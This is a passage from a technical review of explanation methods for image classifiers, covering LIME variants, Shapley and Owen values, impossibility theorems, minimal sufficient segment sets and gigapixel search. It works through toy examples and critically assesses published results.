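Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the picture instead of hiding segments, so it needs no fill. Its index was about 0.9 with 1,024 copies at every width. However, it measures how the score reacts to small changes in the picture's content, as gradient methods do, rather than what happens when a segment is missing. Participants in a small study preferred GLIME's maps to LIME's, particularly for wrong predictions, where GLIME's average rating was 3.42 out of 5 and LIME's was 2.33. This is evidence of plausibility, and the LIME maps came from the Euclidean setting that works badly.

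### BayLIME

BayLIME, the method of Zhao and colleagues, combines the new measurements with an earlier estimate of each coefficient, called a prior. The prior can come from explanations of similar pictures or from another method, such as Grad-CAM. For a single segment, the result is a weighted average:

a = (P / (P + N)) · prior + (N / (P + N)) · new estimate

P expresses confidence in the prior as an equivalent number of earlier measurements, and N is the corresponding number for the new copies. Suppose the prior is 0.08, with P = 300 and N = 100, and two runs of LIME estimate 0.02 and 0.14. BayLIME would return 0.065 and 0.095, reducing the gap between the runs from 0.12 to 0.03.

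The gap shrinks by the same factor whether the prior is right or wrong. A prior of 0.5 would give 0.38 and 0.41, which are just as close together. If the prior is good, BayLIME can be steadier and more accurate than LIME with the same number of copies, and less sensitive to the width, since the prior doesn't depend on it. Zhao and colleagues report improvements in consistency, robustness to the width and fidelity. However, taking the prior from Grad-CAM requires access to the network's internals, which LIME was designed not to need.

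### SLICE

*SLICE*, by Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, starts from a more serious disagreement between LIME runs than a changed ranking. For a photograph that InceptionV3 labelled "Egyptian cat", some of the segments that LIME listed among the five most positive in one run were among the five most negative in another. The two maps would lead a reader to opposite conclusions about whether those segments supported the label.

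SLICE tries to remove such segments before it produces the explanation. It resamples one set of masked copies 10,000 times with replacement and fits a linear model to each resample. If a segment's coefficient changes sign between models, SLICE stops masking that segment and repeats the procedure with the rest. It also replaces LIME's fill with a blur, using the blur strength that gives the best linear fit.

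Bora and colleagues compared SLICE with LIME and BayLIME on 50 pictures from each of two collections, using two networks and 20 runs. SLICE scored much higher than both on their consistency measure, which combines the stability of the signs with the stability of the ranks. The blur alone accounted for more of this gain than the removal of segments. BayLIME used a prior from Grad-CAM, but in three of the four combinations of network and collection, hiding segments in BayLIME's ranked order was more likely than using LIME's order to move the network's score in the wrong direction.

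Part of SLICE's consistency follows from its design, because a method that drops every segment with an uncertain sign will have few sign changes. This is still useful, since no answer for a segment is better than a random one. The blur is a bigger concern because the strengths that Bora and colleagues illustrate range from 0.1 to 1 pixel, which leaves most objects recognizable, so SLICE may mostly measure sensitivity to fine detail. SLICE also had better deletion and insertion scores, but the median improvements over LIME were between 0.002 and 0.01, and the tests used SLICE's own blur. For InceptionV3, SLICE took about 89 seconds per explanation and LIME took 19. With the same time as SLICE, LIME could have used more than four times as many copies and roughly halved its noise.

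### Stability, fit and faithfulness

Most of these comparisons report stability or R², but neither is enough to show that an explanation is correct. Knab and colleagues list instability and a poor surrogate as separate problems, and faithfulness is distinct from both stability and surrogate quality.

An explanation is stable if it stays the same when the method runs again. A method can achieve this by ignoring the classifier, as BayLIME would with an extremely confident prior, so two runs that agree can both be misleading. Instability is more informative, because if two runs give a segment opposite signs, at least one of them has misestimated the coefficient.

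A surrogate fits well if it reproduces the classifier's scores on the masked copies. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026, title shortened) applies LIME to networks that predict how authentic people judge an image to be, and holds that LIME's explanations are meaningful only if the surrogate fits well. This condition is a little too strict. The unweighted fit has an R² of 0.67 for EITHER and 0.43 for ALL, yet its coefficients are exactly right as average effects over all masks. A poor fit does make them unreliable for predicting the effect of a particular mask. For the complete picture, ALL returns 0.8 and its surrogate predicts 0.4. Hiding one segment lowers the real score by 0.8, while the coefficient suggests a fall of 0.2. The error comes from describing joint evidence with a sum, and more copies would not help because the fit already uses every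 possible mask.

A high R² can also be misleading when there are many segments. With 695 segments and 1,000 copies, an unpenalized linear model would reach an R² of about 0.7 on random scores. SLICE uses adjusted R² to correct for this, and testing the surrogate on fresh copies would also guard against it. The fit also depends on how strongly the method changes the picture. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range, so a faint blur can raise R² without making the explanation more informative about missing segments.

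Even a stable surrogate with a perfect fit can be unfaithful. Suppose a network's score for "guitar" falls by 0.01 for every grey segment, wherever it is, because the network reacts to grey patches. A linear model would reproduce the scores exactly, and every run would produce the same map, with equal attributions for all segments. The map would correctly describe the network's response to grey patches, but it wouldn't show which parts of an ordinary photograph the network used to recognize a guitar.

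## Shapley values for segments

When LIME fits ALL with equal weights, each of the three segments gets a coefficient of 0.2. These coefficients add up to 0.6, but revealing all three segments raises the score by 0.8. Shapley values always add up to the full change. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in game theory in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. Here they divide the change in score among the segments.

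### Definition and axioms

Start with every segment hidden and reveal them one at a time in a random order. A segment's Shapley value is the average amount by which the score rises when that segment appears, over all possible orders. As a formula,

φ_i = (1/d) Σ_S [f(x_{S∪i}) − f(x_S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every visible set S that leaves out segment i, |S| is the number of segments in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. The formula averages segment i's effect over all sets of one size, and then averages over the sizes.

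In EITHER, whichever of segments 1 and 2 appears first adds 0.9. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets 0.45, and segment 3 gets 0. In ALL, only the last segment to appear adds anything, and it adds 0.8. Each segment is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 0.8 / 3, or about 0.267.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency, also called completeness: the attributions add up to the score of the full image minus the score of the fully masked one.
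- Symmetry: two segments that add the same amount to every set of other segments get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a segment that never changes the score gets zero.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Occlusion breaks the efficiency axiom, since its attributions add up to 0 for EITHER and 2.4 for ALL. RISE breaks the dummy axiom by giving 0.675 to the segment that doesn't affect EITHER's output. The Banzhaf value satisfies every axiom except efficiency.

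### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP computes Shapley values with a linear fit like LIME's, but with different weights. A mask with m visible segments gets the weight

w = (d − 1) / (C(d, m) · m · (d − m))

This weight is infinite when m is 0 or d, so the surrogate must match the classifier exactly on the fully masked and the complete image. With three segments, the other six masks all have a weight of 1/3. The fit then differs from LIME's equal-weight fit only in that it must match the classifier on those two images, which raises ALL's coefficients from 0.2 to 0.267.

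With more segments, the weights are largest for masks that hide almost everything or almost nothing. If KernelSHAP draws masks for 100 segments in proportion to these weights, about 20 percent of them hide or show exactly one segment. Only about 8 percent hide between 40 and 60 segments, compared with 96 percent of LIME's copies.

A fit to all the masks gives the exact Shapley values, but a fit to a sample of them may not be right even on average. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) therefore derived a version that is provably right on average. They ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from census data. Nearly all of the error was random variation, and the original version had less of it, so they recommend the original. They also suggest pairing every mask with its opposite, which hides the segments that the first mask shows. This reduced the variation further, and it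 should be easy to apply to images.

### Grouping segments to save runs

Computing exact Shapley values for d segments requires the classifier's output for all 2^d masks, which is 1,024 for 10 segments and about a million for 20. The Owen value reduces this number by grouping the segments and using only orderings in which each group's segments appear consecutively.

Suppose segments 1 and 2 of ALL form a group and segment 3 stands alone. Four of the six orders remain:

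| Order | Segment that adds 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 |

Segment 3 is last in half of these orders and gets 0.4, while segments 1 and 2 get 0.2 each. The total is still 0.8, but the credit is now unequal, although the three segments are interchangeable in ALL. If segments 1 and 3 formed the group instead, segment 2 would get the 0.4. Symmetry now holds only within a group, so the grouping affects the explanation.

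With three segments, grouping does not reduce the number of masks, because these four orders still use all eight. It does with larger trees, in which every group splits into two smaller ones. Each split takes two new runs of the classifier and leaves four smaller problems, since the method must score each half once with the other half hidden and once with it visible. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives this recurrence, which adds up to (2/3)(4^k − 1) runs for a balanced tree with k levels of splits. (The paper's closed formula has k − 1 in the exponent, which does not fit the recurrence.) With 64 segments, k is 6 and the total is 2,730 runs, compared with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ masks without groups.

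The number of model runs still grows with the square of the number of segments, so going down to single pixels would take more than a billion runs. The partition explainer in the SHAP software library instead works within a fixed limit on runs. It cuts the image in half along its longer side, then keeps splitting whichever rectangle has the largest total attribution. When it reaches the limit, it divides each rectangle's total equally among its pixels. A rectangle whose contents have strong but opposite effects has a small total, so the explainer may never split it.

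The h-Shap method also uses rectangles and needs fewer runs, but Rashid and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it works only with binary classifiers.

### ShapBPT

Rectangles cut through objects, so it can take many splits to isolate one. Rashid and colleagues replace them with a binary partition tree, which they build from the bottom up. Every pixel starts as its own region, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

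(colour range)² × area × √perimeter

computed for the merged region. The last merge produces the whole image. ShapBPT then works down the tree from there, splitting regions as the partition explainer does.

On 100 images, removing colour from the formula lowered the best overlap between the map and a human-drawn outline of the object by 24 percent. Removing the perimeter lowered it by 4 percent.

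The main comparison covered seven tasks, including explaining a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers on ImageNet photographs, and an anomaly detector on photographs of damaged hazelnuts. For the ResNet-50, tested on 574 photographs, ShapBPT ranked at or near the top on every measure. The partition explainer scored slightly better on insertion but worse on deletion. ShapBPT's advantage was clearest on overlap with the outlines, which mostly measures plausibility.

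One of the seven tasks used an artificial classifier that returns the share of the object's pixels left visible, so the correct explanation is the object's outline. ShapBPT came closer to this outline than the partition explainer did with the same number of runs. But this classifier is additive, so any tree split down to single pixels would give the exact Shapley values. The test therefore shows only that regions based on colour find an object's outline faster than rectangles do, and a real network may not depend on the outline.

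Twenty graduate students also ranked four maps for each of four images.

| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition explainer | 6% | 3.24 |

The difference between ShapBPT and the partition explainer was far too large to be due to chance, but ShapBPT's differences from Grad-CAM and LIME were not significant at the 5 percent level. LIME was at a disadvantage because the comparison gave it one segment for every five masked copies, which makes its coefficients noisy.

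### O-Shap

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) uses the classifier to build the tree. An edge detector first divides the image into small regions. The classifier scores each region alone, with the rest of the image filled with a mean value, and the method merges neighbouring regions that have similar scores.

O-Shap's trees are meant to have a consistency property: if the classifier recognizes a dog in one region, it should also recognize a dog in any larger region that contains it. The proof that they have this property assumes that a merged region scores about the average of its parts. ALL is a counterexample, since each of its three segments scores 0 alone but all three together score 0.8. Because the segments score 0 alone, O-Shap also could not distinguish them from background that the classifier ignores.

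The dummy axiom gives zero to a pixel only if the pixel never changes the score, even when its neighbours are hidden. Part of Zhou and colleagues' case for Owen values is therefore also mistaken, because they argue that the axiom wrongly gives zero to a pixel whose neighbours can replace it. Segment 1 of EITHER, for example, gets 0.45 even though another segment can fully replace it.

To show the savings, they take 50 features in two groups, each with five subgroups of five, and report that the number of evaluations falls from 1.12 × 10¹⁶ to 4,096. Both figures are wrong. The first should be 2⁵⁰, or about 1.13 × 10¹⁵. The second should be 1,024 for one feature's Owen value, or 9,724 for all 50. For one feature, the other group is entirely visible or hidden (2 options), as is each of the other four subgroups in the feature's own group (16 options), while the five features in its own subgroup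 vary freely (32 options). Many of these masks serve several features, so the total for all 50 is less than 50 × 1,024. The grouping still reduces the number of evaluations by a factor of about 100 billion.

O-Shap was tested on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet images whose objects have human-drawn outlines. Mean overlap measures how well the attribution map matches the outlined object, energy inside is the share of the attribution that falls on the object, and the box score measures how well the map matches a box around the object. Higher is better for all three.

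| Method | Mean overlap | Energy inside | Box score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-Shap | 0.338 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 2.52 |
| SHAP | 0.278 | 0.566 | 0.615 | 3.65 |
| h-Shap | 0.225 | 0.478 | 0.494 | 0.48 |
| Occlusion | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.402 | 88.14 |
| RISE | 0.130 | 0.265 | 0.373 | 5.80 |

O-Shap did best on overlap, slightly better than SHAP on energy, and much worse than SHAP on the box score. All three measures mostly reflect plausibility. Zhou and colleagues also list a measure of how predictions change when parts of the image change, which would be more informative about faithfulness, but they report no results for it.

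The running time of 2.5 seconds also doesn't fit the paper's theory, which puts the number of model runs between the square and the cube of the number of features. For the pixels of a 224 by 224 image, even the square is about 2.5 billion. A ResNet-50 cannot run that many times in 2.5 seconds, so the program must stop at larger regions or take some other shortcut.

### Explain Any Concept

A method that uses only a few large segments doesn't need a tree. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses the outlines from Segment Anything as segments and replaces the classifier with a faster one.

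For each image, they run the real classifier on a sample of masked copies and train a small linear network on the results. Its input is the list of visible segments, and its output goes into the classifier's own final layer, which stays fixed. They then estimate the Shapley values from 50,000 random samples of this surrogate, which takes very little compute. Because the final layer includes a softmax, the surrogate can represent some joint effects that LIME's linear model cannot, and could, for example, reproduce ALL almost exactly. But the attributions describe the surrogate, so they are only as good as its match to the classifier.

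On ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-18, Explain Any Concept had an insertion score of 73.6 percent, compared with 50.6 for LIME and 50.5 for KernelSHAP, which both used superpixels. The deletion scores were almost equal, at 6.6, 6.8 and 6.6 respectively. Much of the insertion gain may come from the segments, since the first one revealed is often a whole object.

A test with planted shortcuts gave more direct evidence. The network had learned to give a chosen label to any picture that contained a small trigger, and the trigger worked 99 percent of the time. Removing the three segments that each method ranked highest cut this to 4 percent for Explain Any Concept, 57 percent for LIME and 91 percent for KernelSHAP. However, this comparison also favours large segments, because three of them can cover much of a small picture.

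The method relies on Segment Anything to outline the parts of the image that mattered to the prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) mentions the risk that someone could use the method to explain predictions for medical images with unrelated concepts, such as cats or trains. The method also can't refine a segment that is too coarse. Rashid and colleagues point out that the segments overlap and do not form a tree, so they would need extra processing before Owen values could be computed.

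### Do the axioms justify trust?

Covert and Lee attribute the popularity of Shapley values to their theoretical properties. The usual argument is that a fair division of the score should satisfy the four axioms, that only the Shapley value does, and that people can therefore trust an explanation based on it. The uniqueness is a theorem, but concluding that people can trust the explanation requires several other premises.

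Using Shapley values assumes that their axioms are the right ones. The dummy axiom is hard to reject if the aim is to find out what a classifier uses. Efficiency is more of a choice. It is needed to divide a total into shares, but occlusion violates it and still measures what happens when a segment disappears. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods that satisfy the standard axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so agreement among them is weak evidence that any of them is right.

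The argument also assumes that f(x_S) reflects the absence of the hidden segments, and whether it does depends on the baseline. In the earlier example, the classifier returns 1 if a zebra's head is striped and ignores the body, and one training image in ten shows a zebra.

| Visible | Marginal fill | Conditional fill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head | 1 | 1 |
| Body | 0.1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
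| Shapley values (head, body) | 0.9, 0 | 0.45, 0.45 |

Each pair of values satisfies all four axioms for its own column, but the conditional fill gives half of the credit to a body that the classifier never uses. The axioms don't determine which fill to use, because they apply only once the scores are given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about KernelSHAP, whose correctness depends on how it evaluates the masked inputs.

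Another premise is that the program computes the values accurately. It can do this with 20 segments and a fast classifier, but with hundreds it must sample or group the segments, and grouping alone changed ALL's equal values to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

Finally, shares of the score must answer the question that the user is asking. Impossibility theorems published since 2022 show that they often don't.

### The impossibility theorems

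Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no complete and linear attribution method, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, can guarantee a better answer than random guessing about how a model's output responds to a small change in one feature. This includes whether the score rises, falls or stays the same as a pixel gets slightly brighter.

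For example, suppose the input is a single pixel with brightness 0.8, the baseline is black, and the model returns 0.5 for both. By completeness, the attribution must be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, whether the output is rising steeply, falling steeply or flat at 0.8. The full theorem extends this to many features by constructing, for any attribution and any behaviour near the image, a model that has both.

The theorem makes two assumptions beyond completeness and linearity. First, the feature must vary continuously, and some of the baseline must lie outside the small range that the user asks about. Second, the possible models must include ones that join any behaviour of interest within that range to straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

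The theorem does not apply directly to masking, because a segment has only two states, visible or hidden. But masking has the same kind of ambiguity. A classifier that adds 0.267 for every visible segment has the same Shapley values as ALL, so nobody can tell the two apart from the attributions, even though hiding one segment lowers the first classifier's score by 0.267 and ALL's by 0.8.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on three collections of small images, with ten networks per collection. They used each method's explanations to predict whether brightening or darkening a pixel would raise the score, and whether the pixel had an unusually large effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing, but so did plain gradients and LIME. These results are weak evidence about segments, because the test changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range, which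 hardly affects most networks. On tabular data, where single features matter more, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than SHAP.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on several equally good models ranking the features differently, so the result seems less of a problem for someone explaining one fixed network.

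The 2022 theorem concerns the worst case, but the failures are not confined to the models specially constructed for its proof. For a family of simple random polynomials, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the actual slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time. Random polynomials are not trained networks, however, so defenders of Shapley values can still reply that training may never produce models that fail in this way.

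A better reply is that Shapley values divide the difference in the model's output between the image and a baseline, and were never meant to describe small changes, so the user should choose a baseline that fits the question. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) had already proposed using counterfactual examples as the baseline and showing the direction in which to change each feature. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) later proved formal links between the two kinds of explanation. The reply seems right, but it gives up a common reading of the maps, that a segment with a value of zero has no effect. The theorem also holds for any baseline that meets its conditions, so choosing a more relevant one doesn't avoid it.

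Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first, then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, they calculate that if the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of cases where a 5 percent change in the pixels moves the output by over 1 percent, with no false alarms. With segments, many questions can be answered directly in far fewer runs. For a given fill, one run with a segment hidden shows the effect of hiding it, and one run with only a few segments visible shows whether they are enough to keep the prediction.

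## Finding a smallest set of segments that keeps the prediction

Segments 1 and 2 of EITHER each have a Shapley value of 0.45, but a reader can't tell from these values that either segment would be enough without the other. Instead of scoring each segment, some methods search for a small set of segments that keeps the prediction when the rest of the image is hidden.

### Sufficient, necessary and minimal sets

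A set of segments is sufficient if the classifier still makes its prediction when only that set is visible. Some methods require the predicted class to keep the highest score, and others require its score to stay above a threshold, such as 90 percent of the original. A set is necessary if the classifier no longer makes the prediction when only that set is hidden. Either kind of set is minimal if no smaller set inside it meets the same condition.

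EITHER needs segment 1 or segment 2, and ALL needs all three segments. With a threshold of 90 percent, they have these minimal sets:

| | EITHER | ALL |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | {1} and {2} | {1, 2, 3} |
| Necessary | {1, 2} | {1}, {2} and {3} |
| Both sufficient and necessary | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} |

A minimal set is not always the smallest. If a classifier recognizes a dog from its face alone or from its ears and tail together, both sets are minimal, but the second has twice as many segments.

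Trying every set of segments to find the smallest is rarely practical. With 49 segments, there are more than two million sets of up to five. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) proves that even deciding whether a given set is a minimal explanation is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

Revealing more of an image can change the model's prediction, so hiding the segments of a sufficient set one at a time is not enough to check that the set is minimal. Kelly and Chockler give the example of a picture that ResNet-50 labelled "ladybug". A small set of its pixels was enough for that label, but adding a few more changed the label to "eft", a young newt, even though the complete picture was labelled "ladybug".

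### Learned masks

In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues reduced photographs of scenes to a minimal version by removing segments one at a time for as long as the classifier still recognized the scene. Learned masks use gradient descent instead. In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi gave every pixel an adjustable visibility between 0 and 1. They looked mainly for the smallest area whose removal destroys the score, and also described the reverse task of finding the smallest area that preserves it. For the second task, the mask minimizes a sum such as

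λ₁ · (visible area) + λ₂ · (roughness of the mask) − f(masked image)

The result depends on the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which have no natural values. In 2019, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi introduced extremal perturbations, which remove the trade-off between area and score. Their method fixes the area and finds the mask with that area that has the highest score. It repeats this for other areas to find the smallest one whose highest score passes a threshold.

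More recent versions add conditions. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) trains a small network to produce the mask. The masked image must keep the original image's label and produce similar activations in the classifier's intermediate layers. This should rule out some masks that lead the classifier to the same label in an unusual way, but it requires access to those layers.

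### Greedy selection

Methods that work with fixed segments can build the set one segment at a time, always adding the one that helps most. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, call their version LiMA. It ranks all the segments, so the first few form the explanation and the user decides where to stop. For each candidate set S, it computes

F(S) = 20 · consistency + 5 · collaboration + 0.05 · confidence + 0.01 · effectiveness

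- Consistency is the similarity between the network's features for the image showing only S and the features that represent the class.
- Collaboration is 1 minus the same similarity when S is hidden and the rest is visible.
- Confidence is high when the network's probabilities are concentrated in a few classes.
- Effectiveness adds up how different each segment in S is from the most similar other segment in S, which discourages choosing near-duplicates.

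Consistency therefore rewards segments that are sufficient for the prediction, and collaboration rewards segments that are necessary for it. The method needs the network's feature vector as well as its class scores, so it would not work on an online service that returns only probabilities, although Chen and colleagues call it black-box.

The collaboration term matters when segments raise the score only in combination. Suppose a classifier returns 0.8 if segments 1 and 2 are both visible, 0.1 if they are not both visible but segment 3 is, and 0 otherwise. A greedy search that uses only the score picks segment 3 first, because segments 1 and 2 each score 0 alone. After two steps its score is still 0.1, although the best pair scores 0.8. If we use the score in place of LiMA's feature similarity and ignore the two small terms, segment 1 alone gets 20 · 0 + 5 · (1 − 0.1) = 4.5, and segment 3 gets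 20 · 0.1 + 5 · (1 − 0.8) = 3. LiMA would therefore start with segment 1 (or 2, which ties with it) and complete the pair in the next step.

If the objective is submodular, is zero for the empty set, and never falls when a segment is added, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best value possible with the same number of segments. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher published this theorem in 1978. A submodular objective has diminishing returns, which means that adding a segment to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to any larger set that contains the small one.

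EITHER has diminishing returns, because the second useful segment adds nothing once the first is visible. ALL has increasing returns, because only the last segment adds anything. Some segments also lower the score. An earlier version of the method, presented at a 2024 conference, treated the task as submodular selection and started from an existing attribution map. For LiMA, Chen and colleagues dropped the map. They also no longer assume submodularity, so they claim no approximation guarantee and rely on experiments.

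LiMA saves time by building the ranking from both ends. In each round it evaluates every remaining segment and puts the best one next in the ranking. It then tests which of the eight weakest candidates adds least to the segments already at the bottom, and places that one just above them. With 49 segments this takes 805 evaluations instead of 1,225. Most evaluations need two runs of the network, one with S visible and one with S hidden. The total is at most 1,660 runs instead of 2,500.

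Chen and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures per network, with ResNet-101 among the networks. HSIC scores each area by the statistical dependence between its visibility and the network's output.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.194 | 0.288 | 1,000 |
| RISE | 0.110 | 0.492 | 500 |
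| HSIC | 0.087 | 0.445 | 500 |
| 2024 version | 0.064 | 0.506 | not reported |
| LiMA | 0.057 | 0.654 | 1,660 |

LiMA had more than three times as many runs as RISE and HSIC, and its objective is close to what deletion and insertion measure. HSIC did better than LiMA on a third measure, the correlation between attributions and the effect of hiding random parts (0.581 against 0.420). LiMA's lead over RISE also disappeared in a later test by other researchers. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) ran the official implementations on ResNet-50 and found insertion scores of 0.675 for LiMA and 0.736 for RISE, and deletion scores of 0.141 and 0.130. They used each method's published settings, which for RISE probably meant thousands of masks instead of 500.

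LiMA's ranking is more useful than the attributions it computes from it. The first segment gets a fixed value, and each later segment gets the previous segment's value minus the absolute change it caused in the sum of consistency and collaboration. If we again use the score in place of similarity, LiMA ranks EITHER's segments 1, 2, 3. Adding segment 2 changes the sum by 0.9, so its attribution is 0.9 lower than segment 1's, although the two segments are interchangeable. Adding segment 3 changes nothing, so it gets the same attribution as segment 2, although it has no effect on the classifier's output.

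### Causal explanations

Kelly and Chockler define explanations with the theory of actual causality, which defines causes by what would have happened if some variables had been different. Each pixel is a variable with two states, visible or masked, and the outcome is whether the classifier keeps its original top class. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the class when all others are masked. A complete explanation is a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary.

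Neither definition requires the confidence to stay high. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet-50 labelled a picture "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient explanation kept the label with a confidence of 0.04, which can still be the highest of 1,000 classes. They therefore let the user require a minimum share of the original confidence. The complete explanation that met this requirement had a confidence of 0.757, higher than the whole picture's, and hiding it changed the label to "toilet seat". To match the original 0.6, they had to add pixels until 82 percent of the picture was visible. The added pixels lowered the confidence, although the network labelled them "washbasin" on their own.

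Their program, ReX, finds approximate versions of these sets. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, describe the search:

1. Divide the picture at random into four parts, and test every combination of visible and masked parts.
2. Share out responsibility for the class among the parts, according to the combinations that kept it.
3. Divide the parts in the successful combinations into four again, and repeat.
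4. Start over with a new random division, 20 times by default, and combine the results into a ranking of pixels.
5. Reveal pixels in this order until the original class returns.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) state in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that the number of runs grows with 2^s · n · N, where s is the number of parts, n the number of pixels and N the number of random starts. For a 224 by 224 picture, this product is about 16 million. The actual number of runs must be far smaller, since Kelly and Chockler report about six seconds per picture on a ResNet-50.

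They also applied the last step to rankings from other methods. Across three networks, the sufficient sets covered an average of about 4 percent of the picture with ReX's ranking and 14 percent with LIME's. Sets that also matched the original confidence covered 53 and 54 percent, respectively, so the choice of ranking made almost no difference to their size.

Kelly and Chockler prove that causal explanations are equivalent to the abductive explanations used in formal logic, which guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. The proof covers only sets that keep the prediction in every possible context. For example, an area showing a ladybug would have to keep its label even if the rest of the picture showed a bus, and few small areas would meet that requirement. In their experiments, ReX replaces every masked pixel with zero, so the sets it finds do not have this guarantee.

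### Conformal explainers

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, offer a statistical guarantee instead. They use conformal prediction, a technique that sets a threshold on held-out examples so that a chosen share of new examples will meet it. For a confidence level of 95 percent, the procedure is:

1. Compute an attribution map for each picture in a calibration set.
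2. For each picture, find the highest threshold at which the pixels above it are enough to reproduce the classifier's prediction.
3. Choose a common threshold that is no higher than the individual thresholds of about 95 percent of the pictures.
4. For a new picture, return every pixel whose attribution reaches the common threshold.

A second version returns whole superpixels that contain enough such pixels.

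The paper's theorem states that the chance of leaving out a feature needed for the prediction is at most 5 percent. The calibration and new pictures must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and the 5 percent is an average over pictures, not a limit for each one. The proof also has a gap. It shows that in about 95 percent of cases the new picture's own threshold is at least as high as the common one, so the returned set contains a smaller set that reproduces the prediction. The returned set is guaranteed to reproduce it too only if adding pixels never changes the class, and adding pixels does change the class in the ladybug example.

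The measured results are consistent with this reading. With a ResNet-50 and attributions from FastSHAP, a network trained to estimate Shapley values in one pass, the 95 percent setting gave these results:

| Pictures | Share visible, superpixels | Prediction kept | Share visible, pixels | Prediction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals 10 | 24% | 93.0% | 30% | 86.9% |
| Dogs and Cats | 36% | 94.9% | 19% | 88.7% |
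| Imagenette | 37% | 96.0% | 37% | 84.8% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 57% | 90.5% | 82% | 87.6% |
| Flowers 102 | 95% | 92.7% | 100% | 98.1% |

The pixel version missed the target by six to ten percentage points on four of the five collections, far more than chance would explain with test sets of 1,000 to 9,300 pictures. The superpixel version came closer to the target.

Even if the guarantee is valid, the size of the set matters just as much, because the complete picture always satisfies the guarantee without being informative. For Animals 10, the superpixel sets covered on average about 95 percent of the picture with KernelSHAP's attributions and 24 percent with FastSHAP's.

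### Searching gigapixel images

A microscope image of tissue can have several billion pixels, with a tumour in only a tiny part of it. Masking the image with a coarse grid can miss the tumour, and a fine grid requires too many runs of the classifier. WaFR (Wavelet Find-and-Refine), a method by Danese and colleagues, searches such images from coarse to fine. It returns a ranked map rather than looking for a minimal set, but it also has to choose which combinations to test.

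The search divides the image into a 4 by 4 grid of squares, hides each in turn and records the change in the logit. It fills the hidden square from a very coarse version of the image, in which each cell of a 16 by 16 grid has its mean colour. If a square's effect is more than a quarter of the largest effect at that level, the search splits it into quarters and repeats the process, down to squares 8 pixels wide. It then ranks the areas it did not refine, using 127 random masks and a linear fit.

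If the search splits at most k squares per level, it needs at most 17 + 4kℓ runs, where ℓ is the number of levels. An image with 8,192 pixels per side has eight levels, so splitting one square per level takes at most 49 runs, while occlusion with 8-pixel squares would take more than a million.

Danese and colleagues first tested WaFR on artificial scenes with one checkerboard target among other patterns. At 8,192 pixels per side, WaFR needed about 200 runs, and its highest-ranked pixel lay in the target at least 99.5 percent of the time. For methods that enlarge their masks with the image, the highest-ranked pixel lay in the target at most 7 percent of the time.

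WaFR was then tested on lymph-node slides of 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels, with a classifier that detects tumours. It took a median of 176 classifier runs. Its AUROC, the probability that a patch of tumour ranks above a patch of nearby tissue, was 0.949. The next best masking method, h-Shap, had an AUROC of 0.922, which was not significantly lower. On the slide used for timing, h-Shap took 27,968 runs and WaFR took 458. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals, did better than WaFR at locating tumours and on the deletion score. On ordinary 224-pixel photographs, RISE and the partition explainer had higher insertion scores than WaFR.

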